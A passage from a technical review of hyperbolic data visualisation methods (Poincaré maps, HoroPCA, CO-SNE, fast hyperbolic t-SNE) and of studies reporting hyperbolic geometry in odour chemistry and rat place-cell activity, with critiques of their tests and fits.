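Step 4 can make any cell look like the root, because shifting the disk changes no hyperbolic distance. Moving a cell from norm 0.9 to the centre sends the cell that was at the centre out to norm 0.9, and a cell on the opposite side moves from 0.9 to 0.9945. Klimovskaia and colleagues studied early blood development in mice and picked a root by eye from the cells of the earliest stage. Distance from this root followed the known stages better than an earlier analysis with a different root did, but some of that agreement arises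 because they used the stages to help choose the root. The map also suggested that cells commit to becoming blood or vessel cells earlier than biologists had thought, which the researchers treat as a hypothesis to test in the laboratory.

### HoroPCA

Chami, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *HoroPCA*, adapted PCA to data that are already hyperbolic, such as a ten-dimensional Poincaré embedding. (Chami also led the work on the graph network HGCN.) Flat PCA records each point's coordinate along a direction. In hyperbolic space, a point p on the rim of the ball plays the part of a direction, and the coordinate of x is

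B_p(x) = ln( ‖p − x‖² / (1 − ‖x‖²) ).

B_p(x) is the difference between the distances from x and from the centre to p, which is finite even though both distances are infinite. Points with the same coordinate lie on a horosphere, a sphere that touches the rim at p. HoroPCA slides each point along its horosphere until it reaches the smaller space.

Older methods move each point to the nearest place in the smaller space instead, which shrinks distances badly. A path that stays at least 5 units away from that space becomes at least 74 times shorter. Suppose p is at the right-hand end of a horizontal line through the centre, and x is straight above the centre at norm 0.9, which is 2.94 units from the centre. The older methods move x to the centre, because that is the nearest point on the line. HoroPCA puts x 2.25 units from the centre, on the side away from p.

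Chami and colleagues reduced ten-dimensional embeddings of four hierarchies to two dimensions and measured the average relative error in the distances. PGA projects to the nearest point, and h-MDS is De Sa and colleagues' hyperbolic multidimensional scaling.

| Hierarchy | Nodes | PCA | PGA | h-MDS | HoroPCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced tree | 40 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Evolutionary tree | 344 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.13 |
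| Related diseases | 516 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| PhD advisers and students | 1,025 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.16 |

PCA's large errors are expected because it treats the ball's coordinates as flat. The main experiments don't include t-SNE or UMAP. The scores measure only how well the map matches the ten-dimensional embedding, so a faithful map will reproduce any mistakes in that embedding.

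### CO-SNE

HoroPCA preserves distances overall but can separate close neighbours. Guo, Guo and Yu (2021), in *CO-SNE*, therefore adapted t-SNE to hyperbolic input. They compute both sets of probabilities from hyperbolic distances and add a penalty for changing a point's distance from the origin:

average of (‖xᵢ‖² − ‖yᵢ‖²)²,

where xᵢ is the original point and yᵢ its place on the map. For the first 500 steps, training uses only the t-SNE part, because points are hard to move once they are near the rim.

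CO-SNE's penalty keeps each point's radius in the map the same as in the input. If an embedding of WordNet has general concepts near the centre, the map will too, so it is no further evidence that more general concepts lie closer to the centre.

CO-SNE also replaces 1/(1 + d²) with 1/(1 + (d/0.1)²), which is the same as multiplying every map distance by ten. For the t-SNE part of the loss, this is equivalent to lowering c from 1 to 0.01. The scale parameter in a method like this is therefore a curvature setting. In Poincaré maps, for example, doubling γ is equivalent to quadrupling c.

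Guo and colleagues judged most of their maps by eye. t-SNE and UMAP did poorly on five artificial clusters in hyperbolic space, but both used straight-line distances in the ball, which greatly understate how far apart points near the rim are. t-SNE can start from any table of distances, so a fairer test of flat maps would have used the hyperbolic distances.

The CO-SNE paper's only numerical comparison used 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, each represented by 64 features from a hyperbolic image classifier. A new classifier trained on the two map coordinates correctly identified 61.2 percent of the digits with CO-SNE and 30.2 percent with HoroPCA, compared with 10 percent for random guessing. The paper reports no such score for t-SNE or UMAP.

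The paper also maps 532 mouse blood cells whose data are Euclidean. Guo and colleagues reduced the data to 20 dimensions with PCA and scaled them down to fit inside the ball. They note that the data were not centred, so a cell's radius depends partly on the position of the origin.

### Faster maps

Each step of t-SNE compares every point with every other, which for the full *C. elegans* atlas means billions of pairs. Flat t-SNE avoids most of this work by treating a distant group of points as a single point. *Accelerating hyperbolic t-SNE* (Skrodzki, van Geffen and colleagues, 2024) extends this shortcut to the Poincaré disk by dividing the disk into cells by angle and radius. The method takes flat input and computes pᵢⱼ as ordinary t-SNE does, but uses hyperbolic distance on the map.

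The table gives the average time per step and the share of points whose nearest neighbour on the map belongs to a different class.

| Data | Points | Seconds, exact | Seconds, fast | Error, exact | Error, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatworm cells | 21,612 | 19.3 | 1.6 | 15.9% | 16.1% |
| Handwritten digits | 70,000 | 191 | 4.6 | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| WordNet nouns | 82,115 | 273 | 4.8 | – | – |
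| *C. elegans* cells | 89,701 | 316 | 6.3 | 29.4% | 26.1% |

The fast method mapped the whole *C. elegans* atlas in 45 minutes on an ordinary processor, while Poincaré maps took two to three hours on a graphics processor for fewer than half the cells. Skrodzki and colleagues compare the fast method only with the exact one, so the errors do not show whether a hyperbolic map is better than a flat one.

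*Hyperbolic network embedding via dimensional annealing and Barnes–Hut approximation* (2026) uses the same shortcut to map networks. It scores a map by how well distances explain the links, a test that also works for networks without labels. An older program, Mercator, did better on networks with little or no hidden geometry.

### Points pushed to the rim

In *Revisiting Hyperbolic t-SNE*, a master's thesis from the Delft group behind the fast method, Xia (2025) found an error in the formulas of both CO-SNE and that method. The loss depends on d², and the derivative of d² is 2d times the derivative of d, but both papers leave out the factor d. The original t-SNE paper made the same error, which a second error cancelled in flat space. This cancellation doesn't happen in hyperbolic space, so relative to a pair 1 unit apart, the force between points 10 units apart is ten times too weak, and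 the force between points 0.1 units apart is ten times too strong.

The Delft program also left out the factor that converts a hyperbolic step into a step on the disk. Xia ran it on samples from four datasets, and each time it ended with a worse loss than versions with the factor restored. It stopped early because points got too close to the edge of the disk. The low error on handwritten digits therefore doesn't show that the program had found the layout that minimizes its loss.

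Correcting the mistake made the pictures worse. With the correct forces, nearly all the digits ended up in a thin ring at the rim, where they look the same. For example, two points in the same direction from the center, with norms of 0.999 and 0.9999999999, share a pixel on a disk 1,000 pixels wide. Yet the hyperbolic distance between them is 16.1, which is more than the 15.2 between two points at norm 0.999 on opposite sides of the disk.

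An area calculation suggests why large datasets tend to crowd the rim. If each of 70,000 points needs one unit of area, the disk must have a radius of about 10. Fewer than 1 percent of the points then fit inside norm 0.99, and the rest lie in a ring five pixels wide. This calculation assumes no hierarchy, so a crowded rim is not evidence that the data consist mostly of leaves.

Xia recommends replacing 1/(1 + d²) with a bell curve, e^(−d²/(2σ²)), which lets points settle closer together. The result then depends on σ². At 0.01 the digits clumped in the middle of the disk, and at 5 they went to the rim. This increase in σ² is equivalent to raising c by a factor of 500. The Delft project had also planned to let users vary the curvature, but *Hyperbolic Stochastic Neighbor Embeddings*, a summary from the German research funder DFG, lists this as future work.

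### Checking for a false hierarchy

Any dataset drawn on a disk, even random data, seems to have a root and leaves, because the disk has a centre and a rim. In a structureless cloud of points, a point's average squared distance to the others is its squared distance from the cloud's mean plus a constant. Points near the mean are therefore closest to the rest on average, so a method that preserves distances will tend to put them in the middle. A reader who expects a hierarchy could easily mistake them for general concepts.

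One check is to compare a map with known labels. *A Unified Framework of Hyperbolic Graph Representation Learning Methods* (2026) ran several methods on a binary tree of 31 nodes. Most of them, including Poincaré maps, put higher levels nearer the centre and kept the branches apart. This shows that the methods can recover a tree that is present, but testing whether they also produce one when the data has none takes a second run on shuffled or matched random data with the same settings. Neither run should use the labels to choose the root or the scale.

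As with probes, attributing a map's results to hyperbolic geometry also requires a comparison with a flat map that has the same neighbour graph, the same loss and its own tuned scale.

### Maps of language and vision models

The neural representations Guo and colleagues mapped came from small networks with hyperbolic layers or a hyperbolic latent space. Xia's more recent tests used raw pixels of digit images and a WordNet embedding. For an ordinary language model, whose vectors are Euclidean, Poincaré maps would be a more natural choice than HoroPCA or CO-SNE because they don't require mapping the vectors into a hyperbolic ball first.

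In Nava and Wyart's fit to word co-occurrence, only short distances carry much information about the taxonomy. The neighbour graph might therefore recover branches that the raw vectors obscure, because it uses only short distances and adds them up to get longer ones.

Hubs are the main danger in reading radius as generality. In Quigley's neighbour graph of GloVe vectors, one word had links to most of the others. Most short routes in such a graph run through the hub, so a Poincaré map would probably put it near the centre, where it would look like the root of the vocabulary. Before interpreting radius this way, researchers would need to remove or limit the hubs and check that radius does not simply follow word frequency.

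## Do brains represent odours and places hyperbolically?

Two studies from Tatyana Sharpee's group at the Salk Institute report hyperbolic geometry in biology. The 2018 study examined the smells of fruit and mouse urine and the words people use for odours, and the 2022 study examined neurons that track a rat's location. Both infer the geometry by counting holes in a network of correlations.

### Counting holes

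Giusti, Pastalkova and colleagues (2015), in *Clique topology reveals intrinsic geometric structure in neural correlations*, introduced the method.

1. Compute the correlation between every pair of items, such as the firing of two neurons.
2. Rank the pairs from most to least correlated.
3. Link the pairs one at a time in that order.
4. Fill in every group whose members are all linked to each other. Three such items become a solid triangle, and four become a solid tetrahedron.
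5. After each link, count the holes that remain.

Suppose four neurons A, B, C and D are linked in a ring, which encloses one hole. Linking A to C divides the ring into two triangles, which step 4 fills in, so the hole disappears. A Betti curve plots the number of holes against the share of pairs linked. One curve is for loops, another is for enclosed cavities like the inside of a hollow ball, and a third is for the counterparts of cavities one dimension up.

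To test a flat, spherical or hyperbolic space, researchers draw the same number of random points from it, usually 300 times, and reject the space if the real curves fall outside the range of the simulated ones. *ALBATROSS* (Stier, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study that found activity in the visual cortex consistent with points on a sphere. Neither of the Sharpee group's studies tested a sphere.

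The method uses only the order of the correlations, so researchers don't need to know how correlation translates into distance. They would need to know this to compute Gromov's δ.

### The smells of fruit and mouse urine

Zhou, Smith and Sharpee published the odour study in 2018, and Zhou reprinted it in *Hyperbolic geometry in biological systems* (2021). The study used published measurements of the molecules in four kinds of natural smell. Two molecules count as close if their concentrations are strongly correlated across samples, positively or negatively. Low P values in the table mean a poor fit.

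| Source | Molecules | Samples | P, hyperbolic | P, flat | Dimensions of best flat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberries | 78 | 54 | above 0.19 | below 0.003 | 10 |
| Tomatoes | 66 | 79 | above 0.21 | below 0.003 | 8 |
| Blueberries | 45 | 101 | above 0.25 | below 0.03 | 10 |
| Mouse urine | 69 | 50 | above 0.45 | below 0.003 | 8 |

The hyperbolic model has three dimensions and a radius of 7 in all four cases, with 4 to 5 percent random noise in the distances. More dimensions were possible, but three fitted best. Shuffling the concentrations between samples produced curves like those of random numbers.

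Zhou and colleagues expected odour molecules to form a tree because plants and animals make them in branching chains of reactions. They treated the molecules as leaves, so they placed all the model's points in the outer tenth of the ball's radius. This makes the model hard to distinguish from an ordinary sphere, because in a shell this thin the angle between two points accounts for about 93 percent of the variation in their distance before noise. The same difficulty arises with the bird photographs that Moreira and colleagues' classifiers placed at a single radius. The flat models that failed were filled cubes, so their failure doesn't rule out a sphere.

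Zhou and colleagues then looked for directions on the map that correspond to known properties. An axis of pleasantness derived from strawberries predicted how much people liked different tomatoes, with a correlation of 0.34. For individual molecules, position along such an axis had a correlation of 0.66 with pleasantness, 0.46 with boiling point and 0.33 with acidity. The correlation with pleasantness is partly a result of the method. They scored a molecule's pleasantness by how its concentration correlates with people's liking for the fruit, so molecules whose concentrations rise and fall together get similar scores and are also close together on the map. They scored acidity in a similar way, but boiling point is an independent property.

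Stier and colleagues reanalysed the strawberry data and again rejected flat space using Betti curves. But when they mapped the molecules, a flat map preserved the distances slightly better than a hyperbolic one. The hyperbolic map was more useful for predicting how people rated the fruit, because it had axes for three of the four ratings and the flat map had an axis for only one.

Later work on natural odours mostly builds on the 2018 result. Ghaninia, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Hyperbolic odorant mixtures as a basis for more efficient signaling*, found that positions on a hyperbolic map of floral scents correlate with the nectar and pollen a flower offers. They took the radius of 7 from the earlier study, so their result supports the map's usefulness but doesn't test its geometry again. In *Low-dimensional olfactory signatures of fruit ripening and fermentation*, fruit smells follow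 a spiral on a hyperbolic map as the fruit ripens and rots. The journal eLife rated the evidence "solid", but one reviewer objected that a flat map was also an option, since it explained about 80 percent of the variance. The same reviewer asked for a check on shuffled data, because aligning the separate maps might have created some of the agreement between them.

All these results concern chemicals in the air. A brain might benefit from copying their arrangement, but the measurements involve no neurons.

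### Human descriptions of odours

The 2018 study also used a database in which people rated 127 single-molecule odours on 146 descriptors. In *The structure of human olfactory space*, Koulakov and Rinberg (2013) had already found that a curved two-dimensional surface accounts for more than half the variance in such ratings. Zhou and colleagues asked whether the curvature was negative.

Zhou and colleagues found that a filled three-dimensional hyperbolic ball of radius 1.6 matched the total area under each of the first two Betti curves. Flat space did not match the area under the first curve in any dimension they tried. They added no noise to either model, so this comparison is cleaner than the one for fruit. The real curves had several peaks that evenly spread points could not reproduce. The researchers reproduced those peaks by fitting each odour's position separately, which put most odours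 in one half of the ball.

The hyperbolic map fitted the ratings only slightly better than a flat map of the same dimension. Its distances had a correlation of 0.83 with the differences between ratings, compared with 0.80 for the flat map. At a radius of 1.6, a circle's circumference is 48 percent longer than in flat space, so the fitted curvature is noticeable but far from the range where exponential growth dominates. Medbouhi (2025) builds on the 2018 finding to develop a hyperbolic model of human odour perception.

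### Place cells in rats

The hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, contains neurons called place cells. Each fires mainly when the animal is in certain locations, known as the cell's place fields. Giusti and colleagues compared the Betti curves of 88 place cells with those of random points in flat spaces of 5 to 88 dimensions and found them close. Shuffling the correlations gave curves about ten times as high.

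In *Hippocampal spatial representations exhibit a hyperbolic geometry that expands with experience*, Zhang, Rich and colleagues (2022) tested whether neurons in CA1, a region of the hippocampus, represent space hyperbolically. The group, which is different from HEST's, used 464 neurons from twelve recording sessions. In three sessions, rats ran along an unfamiliar 48-metre track. The other nine were on short tracks or in a 1.8-metre square box.

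In every session, a three-dimensional hyperbolic ball with a radius between 10.5 and 15.5 fitted the Betti curves. Three-dimensional flat space did not fit, and neither did flat spaces of up to ten dimensions in the sessions used to reject flat geometry. Shifting each neuron's spikes in time, which preserves its firing pattern but breaks its relation to other neurons, destroyed the hyperbolic fit.

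The fitted radius grew with the logarithm of the time a rat had spent in the square box, with a correlation of 0.85. Neither time spent outside the box nor running speed explained the growth. Zhang and colleagues propose that a small place field forms once the rat has spent a minimum time in a spot. The number of small fields then grows in proportion to total time. Since the number of points in a hyperbolic ball grows exponentially with its radius, the radius grows with the logarithm of time.

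### Noise and the fitted radius

Zhang and colleagues added 5 percent noise to every distance in both the flat and the hyperbolic models, but relative to the spread of distances, the hyperbolic model has about six times as much noise. In a hyperbolic ball of radius 11.5, most random points lie near the edge, and most distances are close to 21, with a standard deviation of only about 1.2. The noise shifts them by about 1.05. In a flat cube with sides of length 1, distances average 0.66 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the noise shifts them by about 0.035. The flat model might have failed because it had too little noise, and a fair comparison would tune the noise for each geometry separately.

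The fitted radius also depends on the assumed noise. At these sizes, increasing the radius by 1 adds about 2 to nearly every distance, which leaves their order unchanged, so without noise the Betti curves would hardly depend on the radius. A ball of radius 15 with 5 percent noise gives almost the same curves as a ball of radius 10 with 7.8 percent. Because the noise was fixed at 5 percent, any change in how noisy the correlations are would look like a change in radius. CA1 neurons tend to fire less as a place becomes familiar, and fewer spikes make correlations noisier, so the added noise could produce some of the growth in the fitted radius.

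### Place-field sizes and position decoding

The other argument for hyperbolic geometry uses the sizes of place fields. Zhang and colleagues treat neurons with wide fields as the upper levels of a tree and neurons with narrow fields as its leaves. They derive that the number of fields of width s should fall roughly as

p(s) = ζe^(−ζs),

where a larger ζ means more small fields and a larger hyperbolic radius. In one rat on the long track, 264 fields from 63 neurons fitted this formula well. Other researchers have found that field sizes follow a log-normal distribution, which has fewer very small fields. Zhang and colleagues show in simulations that missing the smallest fields and pooling several sessions can make exponential data look log-normal.

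The exponential formula assumes that the width of the fields shrinks by a fixed amount at each level of the tree. If the fields at each level were instead half as wide as those above, twice as many would fit along a track. The number of fields would then double each time the width halved, which is a power law. A good exponential fit is therefore not direct evidence of hyperbolic space.

The formula gave a second measure of growth that avoids the noise problem. On the long track, ζ was larger in stretches where the rats had spent more time (correlation 0.50). It was also larger in stretches with more turns, but this was because the rats ran more slowly there.

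To test whether exponential sizes are useful, Zhang and colleagues simulated neurons with place fields in a flat square and calculated how precisely their firing reveals the animal's position. Exponentially distributed widths gave more information than uniform ones with the same mean, or log-normal ones with the same mean and variance. Too many small fields leave gaps unless there are enough neurons to cover the square, so the best ζ depends on the number of neurons. When they extrapolated the best ζ to the number of active neurons in CA1, it agreed with the radius measured in rats that knew the box well.

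This is a good argument for having fields of many sizes. The argument doesn't require the brain to use hyperbolic distances, since the simulated fields lie in flat space. In the real recordings, position decoding also improved more per spike when the fitted radius was larger (a correlation of 0.70), but both increased with time in the box, so one need not cause the other.

### Many scales on a flat map

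A standard piece of geometry explains why a mixture of field sizes looks hyperbolic. Take a circular field on a flat floor with its centre at (x, y) and radius z, and represent it by the point at height z above its centre. These points form a model of three-dimensional hyperbolic space, the half-space model, with distance

cosh d = 1 + (Δx² + Δy² + Δz²)/(2zz′),

where Δ stands for the difference between two fields and z and z′ are their radii. Two fields with a radius of 10 centimetres whose centres are 1 metre apart are at distance 4.6. Two fields with a radius of 1 metre and the same centres are at distance 0.96, because they overlap heavily.

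For neurons with one field each, a hyperbolic arrangement and a flat map drawn at many scales can thus describe the same thing. The points in Zhang and colleagues' analysis are neurons, not locations, so their result concerns which neurons fire together. It does not show that a rat perceives distances across the floor as hyperbolic.

Wu, Hung and colleagues (2026) study locations instead in *Hyperbolic Neural Population Geometry Benefits Computation*. They give simulated neurons exponentially distributed field widths on a flat floor and define the distance between two locations as minus the logarithm of the overlap between the neurons' responses, plus a constant. They prove that, with enough neurons, the δ of four random locations almost always stays below a bound that becomes negligible relative to the floor's width as the floor grows, so they conclude that the distances are tree-like.

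But δ is measured in the new distance, while the floor is measured in physical distance. When locations are many field widths apart and there are very many neurons, averaging over the widths makes the new distance grow roughly as the two-thirds power of the physical distance. The ratio can then shrink without the distances becoming more tree-like. For the four corners of a large square, δ_rel is about 0.41 whatever the square's size. It would be 1 if all the fields had the same width, so a range of widths does make the distances more tree-like, but they are still far from those of a tree.

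Wu and colleagues also build an artificial memory that stores patterns in hyperbolic space. On handwritten digits, it was more accurate than a flat version by 1.8 percentage points in four dimensions and 0.2 points in 32, but even the larger gap is within the variation between runs. They acknowledge that their theory assumes one field per neuron and equal peak firing rates, assumptions that often fail in large environments.

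### Other tests of brain data

The place-cell result has less independent support than the fruit-odour result. Stier and colleagues reanalysed rat place cells and rejected shuffled data in favour of a geometric model, which is a weaker finding than preferring hyperbolic to flat space. In *Revealing Hierarchical Structure in Hippocampal Spatial Representation*, Kagel and Sharpee used a different fitting method and again concluded that the geometry was hyperbolic, but they are from the group that first reported this.

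Stier and colleagues also applied Betti curves to brain scans of ten people at rest. They divided the brain into 392 regions and measured how blood flow in different places rises and falls together. Correlations between regions fitted hyperbolic space in all ten people and flat space in four. Correlations within regions fitted hyperbolic space in 353 regions and flat space in 166. Hyperbolic models have an adjustable radius and become nearly flat when it is small, so they should fit more often than flat models. Stier and colleagues say that Betti curves alone cannot establish a geometry, and that there should also be a reason to expect it and a practical advantage from using it.

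*Reconceiving the hippocampal map as a topological template* offers a rival account, in which place cells record which places adjoin which rather than the distances between them. In the experiments behind it, researchers dramatically changed the shape of an environment while keeping the order of its parts. The place fields stretched or moved with the environment but kept their order and connections. On this account, neither flat nor hyperbolic distance describes what the cells encode.

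Simulated neurons could help separate these explanations. *Clique Topology Reveals Intrinsic Geometric Structure in Neural Correlations: An Overview* (2016) describes a model that generates spikes only from place fields and an animal's path through a flat environment. The model's Betti curves showed the same signs of geometric structure as those of real neurons, and scrambling the fields removed these signs from the second and third curves. Researchers could run the hyperbolic test on such a model, once with the real range of field sizes and once with all fields the same size. If only the version with varied sizes fitted hyperbolic space, the range of sizes would be enough to explain the fit.
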